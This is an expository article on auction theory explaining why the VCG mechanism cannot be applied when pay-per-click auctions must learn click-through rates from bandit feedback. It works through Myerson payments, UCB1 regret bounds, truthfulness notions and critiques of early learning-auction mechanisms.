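# Why VCG cannot be used when click-through rates must be learned from bandit feedback

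## VCG, pay-per-click auctions and learning from clicks

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism is a way to run auctions and make other collective decisions involving money, in which every participant does best by reporting honestly what each outcome is worth to it. The auctioneer chooses the outcome with the highest total reported value and charges each bidder the value that the others lose because it takes part. William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed the mechanism in separate papers between 1961 and 1973. It is the best-known positive result in mechanism design, the part of economics that designs rules for people who hold private information and may lie about it.

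Search engines sell advertising by auction too. Advertisers bid an amount per click, the search engine places ads beside the search results, and an advertiser pays only if a user clicks on its ad. Pay-per-click was the most common scheme in search advertising when *Truthful Learning Mechanisms for Multi-Slot Sponsored Search Auctions with Externalities* (2014) appeared. An ad's *click-through rate*, or CTR, is the probability that a user clicks on the ad when the search engine shows it.

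VCG is simple to compute if the auctioneer knows the CTRs. Otherwise, the auctioneer must learn them from clicks, which it sees only on the ads it shows. It therefore cannot identify the outcome with the highest total value or calculate what the losing ads would have earned, and VCG requires both.

### Why honest bidding is optimal under VCG

Suppose an advertiser values one click at an amount of money $v$, called its *private value* because only the advertiser knows it. The advertiser submits a bid $b$, which may differ from $v$. If it receives $C$ clicks and pays $P$ in total, its *utility* is $vC - P$. A *dominant strategy* is a way of bidding that yields at least as much utility as any alternative, whatever the other bidders do. A mechanism is *truthful* if bidding one's private value is a dominant strategy for every bidder. In a truthful mechanism, advertisers do not need to guess their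 rivals' bids, and the auctioneer can treat the bids as true values.

VCG in its general form covers any set $X$ of possible outcomes. Write $b_i(x)$ for the value that bidder $i$ reports for outcome $x$. The auctioneer selects $x^*$, the outcome that maximises $\sum_i b_i(x)$, and charges bidder $i$

$$p_i = \max_{x \in X} \sum_{j \neq i} b_j(x) \; - \; \sum_{j \neq i} b_j(x^*).$$

The first sum is the most that the other bidders could get if bidder $i$ were absent, and the second is what they get with bidder $i$ present. The lecture notes *Algorithmic Game Theory* (2020) call the difference bidder $i$'s *externality*. With a single object for sale, the mechanism is a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

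The proof that honesty is optimal takes a few lines. Subtract the payment from bidder $i$'s true value for the chosen outcome:

$$u_i = v_i(x^*) + \sum_{j \neq i} b_j(x^*) - \max_{x \in X} \sum_{j \neq i} b_j(x).$$

Bidder $i$ cannot influence the last term, which contains only other people's bids, so bidder $i$ wants the auctioneer to pick the $x$ that maximizes $v_i(x) + \sum_{j \neq i} b_j(x)$. The auctioneer picks the $x$ that maximizes $b_i(x) + \sum_{j \neq i} b_j(x)$. If $b_i = v_i$, these expressions are the same, so the auctioneer picks the outcome that is best for bidder $i$, and no other bid can improve on that. *Game Theory* (Nebel and Mattmüller, 2019) expresses this argument in one equation, in which a bidder's utility equals social welfare (the total value to everyone) minus a constant.

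The argument that VCG is truthful requires the auctioneer to find the allocation that maximizes welfare. If the auctioneer chooses one that is merely good, a bidder may prefer a different allocation and may gain by bidding falsely. Archer and Tardos's *Truthful Mechanisms for One-Parameter Agents* cites earlier work showing that, for a broad class of problems, no mechanism with VCG payments is truthful if its allocation is suboptimal.

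### An example with known click-through rates

Two advertisers compete for one ad space, and the auctioneer knows both CTRs.

| | Bid per click | CTR | Value per impression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertiser 1 | 1.00 | 10% | 0.10 |
| Advertiser 2 | 1.50 | 5% | 0.075 |

An *impression* is one showing of an ad. Its value is the bid times the CTR, since the advertiser gains nothing from an ad that nobody clicks. Advertiser 1 wins, although advertiser 2 bid more per click. Without advertiser 1, advertiser 2 would have had the space and gained 0.075 of value per impression, so advertiser 1 causes a loss of 0.075 per impression. Ad 1 gets one click per ten impressions on average, so a charge of 0.75 per click collects that amount on average.

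If advertiser 1 values a click at 1.00 and advertiser 2 values one at 1.50, neither gains by changing its bid. Advertiser 1 wins at the same price of 0.75 with any bid above 0.75, and with any lower bid it loses a space that was earning it 0.025 per impression. Advertiser 2 would have to bid more than 2.00 to win, and would then pay 2.00 for clicks worth 1.50.

The winner's price per click is $b_2\mu_2/\mu_1$, where $\mu_i$ is the CTR of ad $i$. This price depends on advertiser 2's CTR, even though ad 2 never ran, but not on advertiser 1's own bid. An auctioneer who estimated advertiser 2's CTR at 4% or 6% instead of 5% would charge 0.60 or 0.90, respectively.

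### Truthful payments when each bidder has one private number

VCG works with any kind of preference, but its only objective is total value. A theorem by Archer and Tardos applies only when each bidder's secret is a single number, but it allows the allocation rule (the procedure that turns bids into decisions) to pursue any objective. Roger Myerson had proved the single-item case in 1981. The theorem applies to pay-per-click auctions because an advertiser's only secret is its value per click. An auctioneer who is still learning CTRs cannot hope to find the exact maximum that VCG requires, but the theorem permits other allocation rules.

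Fix the bids of everyone else, and let $A(b)$ be the number of clicks an advertiser receives if it bids $b$. The rule is *monotone* if raising the bid never reduces $A$. Payments that make the rule truthful exist if and only if the rule is monotone. If a bidder whose bid shrinks to zero is to pay nothing, there is only one way to set them:

$$P(b) = b\,A(b) - \int_0^b A(u)\,du.$$

(Archer and Tardos studied machines with private costs, where the load on a machine must fall as its announced cost rises. For buyers, the allocation must rise with the bid.) With these payments an honest bidder never loses by taking part, and the auctioneer never has to pay an advertiser.

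To see why monotonicity is necessary, take two possible values $x < y$. An advertiser with value $x$ must not gain by bidding $y$, so $xA(x) - P(x) \geq xA(y) - P(y)$. Likewise, an advertiser with value $y$ must not gain by bidding $x$, so $yA(y) - P(y) \geq yA(x) - P(x)$. Adding the two inequalities cancels the payments and leaves $(y - x)(A(y) - A(x)) \geq 0$. Since $y > x$, the higher bid must bring at least as many clicks as the lower one.

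The payment formula makes honest bidding optimal when $A$ is monotone. An advertiser with value $v$ who bids $b$ has utility $(v-b)A(b) + \int_0^b A(u)\,du$, which equals $\int_0^v A(u)\,du$ for an honest bid. Bidding below $v$ lowers its utility by $\int_b^v (A(u) - A(b))\,du$, and bidding above $v$ lowers it by $\int_v^b (A(b) - A(u))\,du$. Neither loss is negative when $A$ is monotone. In the two-advertiser example, advertiser 1's expected clicks per impression are 0 for bids below 0.75 and 0.10 above. Its payment is $1.00 \times 0.10 - 0.25 \times 0.10 = 0.075$, which equals the VCG charge.

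A rule with more steps makes the integral clearer. Suppose that, over a whole campaign, an advertiser would get no clicks for a bid below 0.40, 20 clicks for a bid between 0.40 and 0.80, and 50 clicks for anything higher. If it bids 1.00, it gets 50 clicks. The integral is $0.40 \times 20 + 0.20 \times 50 = 18$, so the bill is $50 - 18 = 32$. This amounts to paying 0.40 for each of the first 20 clicks and 0.80 for each of the other 30, the lowest bids that would have won them.

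The advertiser bid 1.00, but its bill of 32 depends on the 20 clicks that it would have received had it bid 0.50. In general, the integral in the payment formula runs over bids that the advertiser did not submit, except at its upper end point. An auctioneer can still compute the payment if it can rerun the allocation rule on paper with those bids.

### An auction that has to learn

Earlier research on search advertising mostly treated click-through rates as known. Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins (2008), in *Characterizing Truthful Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanisms*, argued that advertisers would consider the learning process when they bid, because it affects what they earn, and proposed a model that has since become standard for studying this problem.

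There are $n$ advertisers, and advertiser $i$ has a private value $v_i$ per click. Each submits one bid $b_i$ before round 1. In each of $T$ rounds the auctioneer shows one ad, which it may choose on the basis of the bids and of the clicks it has seen so far, and then observes whether the user clicks. It learns nothing about what the user would have done with any other ad. After round $T$ it sends out the bills. Neither the auctioneer nor the advertisers know anything about the CTRs at the start, and they do not even share a probability distribution over what the CTRs might be. Both the choice of ads and the bills can depend only on the bids and on the clicks the auctioneer observed. (A mechanism for which the auctioneer can always work out the bills from those observations is *information-feasible*.)

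Babaioff and colleagues deliberately made some of the model's assumptions favorable to the auctioneer. The auctioneer bills at the end, when it has all the data it will ever have, so anything impossible here is also impossible for an auctioneer who must bill after every round. Each advertiser also bids only once. A richer model in which values change and advertisers rebid every round includes the constant-value case, so the negative results apply there too. Real auctions also have several ad slots per page and information about each user, which the model omits to isolate the interplay between learning and strategic bidding.

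Payments cancel out of social welfare because the auctioneer receives whatever advertisers pay. Welfare is therefore the total value of the clicks, which depends only on the allocation rule. According to the 2008 paper, a search engine should care about welfare instead of its own revenue because platforms compete, and one that leaves advertisers better off attracts more of them.

### Bandits, regret and UCB1

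If every advertiser bids honestly, the auctioneer faces only a statistical problem, known as the *multi-armed bandit* problem. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that pay out at different unknown rates. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes the basic version, in which an algorithm chooses one of several options, or arms, in each round, collects a random reward from that arm, and tries to maximize its total reward. In the auction, each ad is an arm, and the reward is the value per click if the user clicks and zero otherwise.

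With *bandit feedback*, the learner sees only the reward of the arm it chose. An investor who buys one stock each morning, by contrast, can see in the evening how all the others did, which Slivkins calls full feedback. A website that shows a visitor one headline or ad never learns how that visitor would have reacted to a different one.

Under bandit feedback the auctioneer has to split its rounds between *exploration*, showing ads to learn about them, and *exploitation*, showing the ad that looks best so far. An auctioneer that only exploits can get stuck showing the worse ad. In the two-ad example, suppose the auctioneer shows each ad 20 times and from then on always shows the one with the higher average. With probability $0.9^{20}$, about 12%, ad 1 gets no clicks in its 20 showings, and with probability 64% ad 2 gets at least one. Both happen about 8% of the time. Ad 2's average then stays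 above zero, so the auctioneer never shows ad 1 again, even though it is the better ad.

*Regret* measures the damage. It is the total value lost compared with always showing the ad with the highest value per impression:

$$R(T) = T \max_i v_i \mu_i - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} v_{i(t)}\,\mu_{i(t)}\right],$$

where $i(t)$ is the ad shown in round $t$. In the example each showing of ad 2 adds $0.10 - 0.075 = 0.025$ to the regret, so an auctioneer stuck on ad 2 for a million rounds gives up 25,000 out of a possible 100,000. Regret that grows in proportion to $T$ means that the auctioneer never stops making the mistake. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

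One of the standard ways to keep regret low is the upper-confidence-bound algorithm UCB1, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, introduced. Rewards have to lie between 0 and 1, so in an auction a click on ad $i$ counts as $b_i$ divided by the highest bid allowed, the conversion that Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins (2010), in *Truthful Mechanisms with Implicit Payment Computation*, use. The auctioneer shows every ad once. From then on it computes for each ad the score

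$$\text{average reward so far} + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln T}{s_i}},$$

where $s_i$ is the number of times it has shown ad $i$, and shows the ad with the highest score. (The original version has the current round number in place of $T$, so the auctioneer need not fix the length of the auction in advance.) The square root is a margin of error. An ad can score highly because it has done well or because the auctioneer has hardly tried it, and both are reasons to show it. As the bids enter the average rewards, they also influence which ads the auctioneer tests and for how long.

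The analysis is short enough to give here. With probability at least $1 - 2/T^2$, every ad's true mean reward stays within its margin of the observed average throughout. Suppose so, and suppose the algorithm shows an inferior ad $i$ whose mean falls short of the best by $\Delta_i$. Ad $i$ had the top score, so its score was at least that of the best ad, which in turn was at least the best ad's true mean. But ad $i$'s score exceeds its own true mean by at most two margins. Hence $\Delta_i \leq 2\sqrt{2 \ln T / s_i}$, which rearranges to

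$$s_i \leq \frac{8 \ln T}{\Delta_i^2}.$$

UCB1 cannot show a clearly inferior ad many times, so each inferior ad adds at most about $8 \ln T/\Delta_i$ to the regret. This bound becomes very large when $\Delta_i$ is tiny, but then each showing of the ad also loses little, and balancing the two effects gives a regret of order $\sqrt{nT \log T}$ whatever the CTRs are. Slivkins also proves that for any bandit algorithm some CTRs force a regret of order at least $\sqrt{nT}$, so UCB1 is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible. It achieves this by adapting its exploration to the results. An auctioneer who instead fixes a block of test rounds beforehand and then commits to the apparent winner gets a regret bound of order $T^{2/3}$ (for a fixed number of ads, ignoring logarithms).

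When clicks are rare, these guarantees become useful only after many rounds. In the example, with 1.50 as the highest allowed bid, the scaled rewards average 0.067 and 0.05. Over a million rounds, the bound allows almost 400,000 showings of ad 2 and a loss of nearly 10,000, though it is probably loose. In simulations by Auer and colleagues, a variant of UCB1 with a more finely tuned margin did substantially better than the original in essentially every case, but they could not prove a regret bound for it.

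### Honest for every pattern of clicks, or only on average

The clicks in a learning auction are random, so "bidding honestly is optimal" can mean two different things. The *click realisation* is a table with a row for each ad and a column for each round, in which each cell records whether that round's user would click on that ad. In each round, the auctioneer sees only the cell for the ad it showed.

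A mechanism is *ex-post truthful* if honest bidding is optimal for every click realisation. It is *stochastically truthful* if honest bidding is optimal on average over the random clicks, whatever the CTRs are. Ex-post truthfulness implies stochastic truthfulness, because an inequality that holds for every realisation also holds on average. The converse is false, as an example with two rounds shows.

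| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ad 1 | no click | click |
| Ad 2 | no click | click |

Suppose the auctioneer shows the higher bidder in round 1, keeps that ad for round 2 if the user clicks, and switches to the other ad if not. On this table the higher bidder gets no clicks and the lower bidder gets one, so advertiser 1 would do better to bid low, lose the first round and collect the click in the second. Because raising the bid reduces its clicks, Myerson's theorem implies that no payment rule can make this allocation ex-post truthful, even if the auctioneer knew the complete table. In expectation, however, the higher bid gets more clicks. With CTRs of 10% and 5%, advertiser 1 expects $0.10 + 0.10 \times 0.10 = 0.11$ clicks as the higher bidder and $0.95 \times 0.10 = 0.095$ as the lower one. The rule is therefore monotone in expectation, so stochastic truthfulness remains possible.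 Babaioff and colleagues (2010) use the same pattern of clicks to argue that UCB1 can violate monotonicity on a fixed click table.

Babaioff and colleagues gave several reasons in 2008 for requiring ex-post truthfulness, although it is harder to achieve than stochastic truthfulness. Stochastic truthfulness makes honesty optimal only for an advertiser who cares about average profit and not about risk, and it assumes that each ad's CTR stays constant. Under ex-post truthfulness, honesty is optimal whatever the advertiser's attitude to risk or beliefs about CTRs, even if users' habits change during the campaign.

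Auctioneers can also introduce randomness, for example by choosing at random which ad to show. The 2010 paper calls a mechanism ex-post truthful if, for every click realisation, honest bidding is optimal on average over the auctioneer's random draws. The auctioneer fully controls these draws, whereas any assumption about how clicks behave may be false.

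## Why one run of a learning auction does not reveal what VCG needs: the first attempts, to 2008

An auctioneer that learns CTRs from bandit feedback cannot pick VCG's outcome, because the best outcome depends on CTRs it does not know. It also cannot compute VCG's charges, because they depend on the clicks that losing ads would have received in rounds that went to the winner. The auctioneer never sees those clicks, however long the auction runs.

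### Choosing the best outcome

An outcome of the learning auction is a list of the ads that run in each of the $T$ rounds. With the bids of 1.00 and 1.50 from the earlier example, the best list has ad 1 in every round if the CTRs are 10% and 5%, and ad 2 in every round if they are 5% and 10%. The auctioneer cannot tell these cases apart before the first click.

No learning strategy, meaning a plan for which ad to show after every possible sequence of clicks, has the highest expected welfare whatever the CTRs are. If ad 1 is the better ad, no plan beats always showing ad 1, and the same holds for ad 2. A plan that tries both ads loses some welfare in either case. The best strategy can therefore be defined only relative to a *prior*, a probability distribution over the CTRs that is fixed at the start. This is why Babaioff and colleagues wrote in 2008 that exact maximization without a prior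 is not only impossible but "not well-defined".

UCB1 comes close to the value of the best ad, but VCG's payments guarantee honest bidding only if the auctioneer finds the exact maximum.

### Charging for clicks that nobody saw

Suppose the auctioneer learns from a reliable source that ad 1 is worth more per impression. It shows ad 1 in every round and loses no welfare, but it still cannot compute the VCG price. That price per click is $b_2\mu_2/\mu_1$, or $1.50\,\mu_2/0.10$ once the auctioneer has measured ad 1's CTR. The auctioneer knows only that $1.50\,\mu_2$ is below 0.10, so the price could be anything from 0 to 1.00. More rounds do not narrow this range, because the auctioneer never shows ad 2.

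Showing ad 2 occasionally reduces this uncertainty. After 1,900 showings, the standard error of its estimated CTR is about half a percentage point, which still means an error of 0.075 on a price of 0.75. Those showings have cost 47.50 in lost value. Devanur and Kakade (2009), in *The Price of Truthfulness for Pay-Per-Click Auctions*, explain that truthful prices often depend on the losing bidders, so an auctioneer that shows the winner too often may lack accurate enough estimates to charge it properly.

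With known CTRs, the auctioneer needs only computing time to find these counterfactuals. To charge $n$ bidders under VCG, it computes the allocation $n$ more times, each time with one bidder removed. To use Myerson's payment formula, it recomputes the allocation at lower bids. In the 2015 version of their paper on payment computation, Babaioff and colleagues describe a 2004 shortcut that estimates the integral in Myerson's formula by random sampling, but it still needs one extra run per bidder.

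A learning auctioneer gets only one run, because simulating a run with other bids would require clicks it never observed. *Multi-parameter Mechanisms with Implicit Payment Computation* (Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2013) calls this the *no-simulation constraint*. The constraint also arises outside advertising. For example, a network router that schedules data packets may be unable to reconstruct what it would have done under other bids, because it did not observe when some packets arrived or lacked the memory to record their arrival times.

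A mechanism is information-feasible if it can operate under the no-simulation constraint. This means that for every set of bids, every click realisation and every random draw by the auctioneer, the information available to the auctioneer determines the payments uniquely. To show that a rule fails, it is enough to find two click realisations that look identical to the auctioneer under the bids it received but require different payments.

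For some allocation rules, the auctioneer can compute truthful payments from the clicks it observes. Suppose it shows the highest bidder's ad in every round and ignores the clicks. If that bidder had bid below the second-highest bid, they would have received no clicks, whatever users would have done. The payment that makes truthful bidding optimal is therefore the second-highest bid times the number of clicks, all of which the auctioneer saw. But this rule will keep showing the same ad even if nobody clicks it.

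### Two rounds, two possible bills

A problem arises when the auctioneer uses clicks to decide which ad to show next. Suppose advertiser 1 bids 2 and advertiser 2 bids 1 in a two-round auction. In round 1, the auctioneer shows the higher bidder's ad. If that was ad 1, it shows ad 1 again in round 2. If it was ad 2, it shows ad 2 again only if the user clicked, and otherwise switches to ad 1.

This rule is monotone for every click realisation. If advertiser 1 bids above 1, it gets both rounds. If it bids below 1, it gets at most round 2. If advertiser 2 outbids advertiser 1, it gets round 1 and perhaps round 2, and otherwise it gets nothing. Raising a bid therefore never reduces an advertiser's clicks, so by Myerson's theorem truthful payments exist, and an auctioneer who could see the whole click table could compute them. Babaioff and colleagues call such a rule truthful "with unrestricted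 payment computation".

Now suppose that ad 1 runs twice and gets two clicks. Its bill is $b\,A(b)$ minus the integral of $A$ over all lower bids. The first term is $2 \times 2 = 4$. For bids between 1 and 2, advertiser 1 would also have received two clicks, which contributes 2 to the integral. For bids below 1, the auctioneer would have shown ad 2 in round 1, and what happened next would have depended on the user:

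- If the user would have ignored ad 2, the auctioneer would have switched to ad 1 in round 2 and ad 1 would have received one click. The integral is $2 + 1 = 3$ and the bill is 1.
- If the user would have clicked on ad 2, ad 2 would have run again and ad 1 would have received nothing. The integral is 2 and the bill is 2.

The auctioneer showed ad 1 to that user, so it cannot tell the two realisations apart. Truthfulness requires a different payment in each, so no payment rule makes this allocation both ex-post truthful and information-feasible. The same problem arises if ad 1 gets a click only in round 2.

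| Clicks on ad 1 | Bill if the user would have ignored ad 2 | Bill if the user would have clicked on ad 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both rounds | 1 | 2 |
| Round 1 only | 1 | 1 |
| Round 2 only | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

No compromise price $p$ for the two clicks works. If $p$ is more than 1 and the user would have ignored ad 2, an advertiser with a value $v$ between 1 and $p$ should bid below 1. It then gets one free click, worth $v$, instead of the $2v - p$ it would have earned by bidding honestly. If $p$ is less than 2 and the user would have clicked on ad 2, an advertiser with a value between $p/2$ and 1 should bid above 1. It then earns $2v - p$, which is positive, instead of zero. To prevent both lies, $p$ would have to be at most 1 and at least 2.

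This rule still fails if we require only stochastic truthfulness. The expected payment would have to be $\mu_1(1 + \mu_2)$, but an auctioneer that has shown only ad 1 has observed nothing that depends on $\mu_2$.

### Why running estimates fail

A natural fix is to replace each ad's unknown CTR with a running estimate. The auctioneer shows the ad with the highest score (bid times estimated CTR) and, for each click, charges the winner the second-highest score divided by the winner's estimated CTR. If the estimates are correct, this is exactly the VCG price.

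Suppose there are two advertisers and two rounds. Advertiser 1 has a value of 1 per click and a true CTR of 0.5. Advertiser 2 bids 0.9 and has a true CTR of 0.2. Both CTR estimates start at 0.5 and move halfway towards each new observation, so a click raises an estimate of 0.5 to 0.75, and no click lowers it to 0.25.

Suppose first that advertiser 1 bids its true value of 1.

- *Round 1.* The scores are 0.50 and 0.45, so ad 1 runs at a price of $0.45/0.5 = 0.90$ per click. The user clicks with probability 0.5, which gives an expected profit of $0.5 \times 0.10 = 0.05$.
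- *Round 2 after a click.* Ad 1's estimate is now 0.75 and its score 0.75 against 0.45. It runs again, at $0.45/0.75 = 0.60$ per click, for an expected profit of $0.5 \times 0.40 = 0.20$.
- *Round 2 after no click.* Ad 1's score has dropped to 0.25. Ad 2 runs, and advertiser 1 earns nothing.

The total is $0.05 + 0.5 \times 0.20 = 0.15$.

Now suppose that it bids 0.6.

- *Round 1.* The scores are 0.30 and 0.45, so ad 2 runs and advertiser 1 earns nothing.
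- *Round 2 after a click on ad 2*, which has probability 0.2. Ad 2's score rises to $0.9 \times 0.75 = 0.675$ and it runs again. Advertiser 1 still earns nothing.
- *Round 2 after no click on ad 2*, which has probability 0.8. Ad 2's score falls to $0.9 \times 0.25 = 0.225$, below 0.30. Ad 1 runs at $0.225/0.5 = 0.45$ per click, for an expected profit of $0.5 \times 0.55 = 0.275$.

The total is $0.8 \times 0.275 = 0.22$, almost half as much again as honesty earns.

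The starting estimate of 0.5 overstates ad 2's true CTR of 0.2, and until ad 2 is tested, its inflated score sets advertiser 1's price. By bidding low, advertiser 1 gives up a round worth only 0.05 to it. The auctioneer shows ad 2 instead and discovers that it is weak, so advertiser 1 pays half the price in the next round. The two advertisers are no worse off, but expected welfare over the two rounds falls from 0.84 to 0.616, and the auctioneer's expected revenue falls from 0.65 to 0.316.

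The problem is that advertiser 1's bid determines which ad the auctioneer tests, and therefore what the estimates will be. If no bid could influence the estimates, prices based on them would be truthful even if the estimates were wrong. The profit figures are averages over the random clicks, so this auction is not even stochastically truthful.

### Gonen and Pavlov: truthful with high probability

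Search engines in 2007 gave new advertisers enough showings to estimate their CTRs, and used heuristics to limit the resulting loss of welfare. Gonen and Pavlov (2007), in *An Incentive-Compatible Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanism*, knew of no analysis that bounded this loss. They proposed an auction that would learn the CTRs with as little sampling as possible and still give advertisers a reason to bid honestly. Babaioff and colleagues credit them with starting the study of such mechanisms.

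In the version with a single ad space, advertisers bid once and all of them enter a pool. In each stage the auctioneer shows every ad in the pool once and updates its score, the bid times the observed CTR. It then drops any ad whose score trails the leader's by at least $2\gamma_l$, where

$$\gamma_l = \sqrt{\frac{\log(c\,n\,l^2/\delta)}{l}}.$$

Here $l$ is the stage number, $c$ is a constant the auctioneer can tune, and $\delta$ is the accepted probability of error (unrelated to resampling). The margin shrinks as evidence accumulates. When one ad remains, the auctioneer shows it until the end and charges, for each click, the second-highest score divided by that ad's running estimate, which is the price from the two-round example above.

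Gonen and Pavlov claimed that, with high probability over the clicks, no advertiser could gain by lying, and that the auctioneer could make the probability of failure arbitrarily small by raising $c$, which would require more sampling. They also claimed that the auction was truthful in expectation, but the workshop paper gives no proof. Welfare, they said, would be optimal except for a tightly bounded loss from sampling.

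In the running-estimates example, advertiser 1 profited from a bid of 0.6 by giving up 0.05 in round 1 and gaining 0.12 in round 2. Gonen and Pavlov overlook this possibility. They check that an advertiser cannot gain by lying in any one period, and conclude that it cannot gain over the whole auction, on the grounds that nobody would profit by losing in some periods to win more in others. Their proof is also circular in places, since truthfulness assumes that the auctioneer finds the best ad, and finding the best ad assumes honest bids. They noticed this and argued that the probabilities of truthfulness and of finding the best ad rise and fall together, but that does not show that either is high.

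*Dynamic Cost-Per-Action Mechanisms and Applications to Online Advertising* (Nazerzadeh, Saberi and Vohra, 2008), presented at a conference in April 2008, cited the result as showing that honest bidding is, with high probability, a weakly dominant strategy. Gonen and Pavlov (2009) repeated the claim that January in *Adaptive incentive-compatible sponsored search auction*. But Babaioff and colleagues reported that the mechanism lacks the claimed properties, and that Gonen and Pavlov had confirmed this to them.

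Devanur and Kakade gave the reason in a footnote. Only one pricing would make this allocation rule truthful, and it depends on clicks that the auctioneer does not observe, even with a single ad space. An advertiser that bids high pushes its rivals out of the pool early. Had it bid less, they would have stayed longer, and the auctioneer would have tested them in rounds that it instead gave to the winner. The truthful price depends on how those tests would have gone. Devanur and Kakade used this in their proof that truthfulness limits what a learning auction can achieve.

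### Nazerzadeh, Saberi and Vohra: almost truthful in the long run

Nazerzadeh and colleagues weakened the requirement instead. Their setting is pay-per-action advertising, in which an advertiser pays only when a user takes an action such as buying something or filling out a form. The publisher can see clicks but not sales, so after each showing the advertiser has to report what that showing was worth, and may lie. In the basic mechanism, the auctioneer estimates each advertiser's average value per showing from these reports, without using bids or assuming a prior.

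An ordinary second price does not work here because the auctioneer sometimes picks the wrong ad, and its advertiser would then pay more than the showing was worth. Waiving the charge after a low report would reward low reports.

In round $t$, their mechanism explores with probability $\eta(t)$, giving the showing free to an advertiser chosen uniformly at random. Otherwise it gives the showing to the advertiser with the highest estimated value. That advertiser pays only when it next wins this way, and the auctioneer then recalculates the price of all its past wins. For a win in round $k$, the advertiser owes the smaller of the best rival's value in round $k$, as now estimated, and its own value as estimated in round $k$.

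Suppose an advertiser wins with an estimate of 0.50. When it next wins, the best rival's estimate is 0.30, so it pays 0.30 for the earlier showing. By its third win, the rival's estimate has fallen to 0.20. The advertiser now owes 0.20 for each of the two past showings, or 0.40 in total. It has already paid 0.30, so it pays 0.10. An honest winner thus gets back what it overpaid when its rival's estimate was too high. That overcharge made shading attractive in the running-estimates example. The free random showings ensure that the auctioneer keeps testing the rival.

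The guarantees are asymptotic, meaning that they describe what happens as the number of rounds grows. Let $U_i(T)$ be advertiser $i$'s expected profit over $T$ rounds if it reports honestly, and $\widetilde{U}_i(T)$ the most it could expect from any other strategy, assuming in both cases that everyone else is honest. *Asymptotic Bayesian incentive compatibility* requires

$$\widetilde{U}_i(T) - U_i(T) = o(U_i(T)),$$

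so that the gain from lying becomes a vanishing fraction of honest profit. Nazerzadeh and colleagues also prove, under suitable conditions, that the welfare loss becomes a vanishing fraction of total welfare, and that honest advertisers do not lose by taking part in the long run.

The proof relies on the free showings. An honest advertiser collects about $1/n$ of their total value. A liar can exploit only the errors in the auctioneer's estimates, plus one showing it has not yet paid for. If the accumulated errors are small next to the value of the free showings, lying hardly matters. For values drawn independently from a fixed distribution in each round, they set

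$$\eta(t) = \min\{1,\; n\,t^{-\epsilon} \ln^{1+\epsilon} t\}, \qquad 0 < \epsilon \leq \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

The errors then add up to order $T^{(1+\epsilon)/2}$ and the free showings to order $T^{1-\epsilon}\ln^{1+\epsilon} T$. At $\epsilon = 1/3$ both powers are $T^{2/3}$, so the free showings are larger only by a logarithmic factor. The argument would fail with less exploration.

With two advertisers and $\epsilon = 1/3$, the formula has the auctioneer give a free showing to a random advertiser in practically all of the first 170,000 rounds. The probability of this is still 66% in round one million and 11% in round one billion. Free showings for newcomers also give advertisers a reason to register under several names. Nazerzadeh and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest charging advertisers by the click if they lack a reliable history.

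Babaioff and colleagues objected to the notion of truthfulness behind these theorems, though they did not dispute the theorems themselves. Approximate truthfulness is reasonable if advertisers lie only for large gains. If they will also lie for small gains, they may still have a rational reason to lie, perhaps by a lot. Honest reporting is then not an exact Nash equilibrium (in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone), and an advertiser who suspects others are lying may have more reason to lie itself. The outcome could be unpredictable and far from efficient.

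The definition partly supports them, because it limits the gain from lying only relative to honest profit. At $\epsilon = 1/3$ the proof allows gains that grow in proportion to $T^{2/3}$, and it assumes that all other advertisers are honest. Babaioff and colleagues studied exact truthfulness, and called it a worthy and challenging open question whether comparable limits hold for approximately truthful auctions.

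## VCG with agreed beliefs about click rates, 2006 to 2013

VCG fails in a learning auction when the auctioneer knows nothing about the CTRs beyond what the clicks reveal. It works again if the auctioneer and all the advertisers share a prior. Each learning strategy, or *plan*, then counts as one outcome. If $C_i(x)$ is the number of clicks that plan $x$ brings advertiser $i$, the prior determines its average $\mathbb{E}[C_i(x)]$. Some plan $x^*$ therefore has the highest total expected value, and the auctioneer can charge

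$$p_i = \max_x \sum_{j \neq i} b_j\,\mathbb{E}[C_j(x)] - \sum_{j \neq i} b_j\,\mathbb{E}[C_j(x^*)].$$

This is the usual VCG charge with expected clicks in place of actual ones. The earlier proof that truthful bidding is optimal still holds, as long as each advertiser cares only about its expected profit and computes it from the same prior. The charge does not depend on actual clicks, so the auctioneer could bill advertisers before round 1.

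### Two rounds with an untested ad

Suppose there are two rounds and both advertisers value a click at 1. Ad 1 has a known CTR of 0.5. Ad 2 has a CTR of 0 or 1 with equal probability.

| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Ad 1 twice | 1 |
| Ad 2 twice | 1 |
| Ad 1, then ad 2 | 1 |
| Ad 2 first, again after a click, otherwise ad 1 | $0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 1.25$ |

The best plan tests ad 2 first, because a single showing reveals whether it is any good. Without ad 2, ad 1 would run twice and earn 1. Under the best plan, ad 1 earns $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, so advertiser 2 pays the difference, 0.75. Advertiser 1 pays nothing, because its ad runs only when ad 2 has turned out to be worthless. Each advertiser expects a profit of 0.25, which equals what it adds to total welfare.

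The auctioneer never learns whether a user would have clicked on ad 1 in round 1, but it doesn't need to, because the bill uses the average. However, bidding honestly is optimal only on average. Advertiser 2 pays 0.75 and gets either two clicks or none, so half the time it loses money and regrets having bid honestly.

### When an advertiser doubts the prior

Suppose now that advertiser 2 thinks its ad has a 0.3 chance of being good, not 0.5. If it bids honestly, it expects 0.6 clicks but still has to pay 0.75, for an expected loss of 0.15. It would do better to bid below 0.75, because the auctioneer would then show ad 1 twice and charge advertiser 2 nothing. An optimistic advertiser can instead gain by overbidding. If advertiser 2 valued a click at 0.50 but thought its ad had a 0.9 chance of being good, it would expect to gain 0.15 by bidding above 0.75. If the auctioneer's prior is right,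 that overbid cuts expected welfare from 1 to 0.75.

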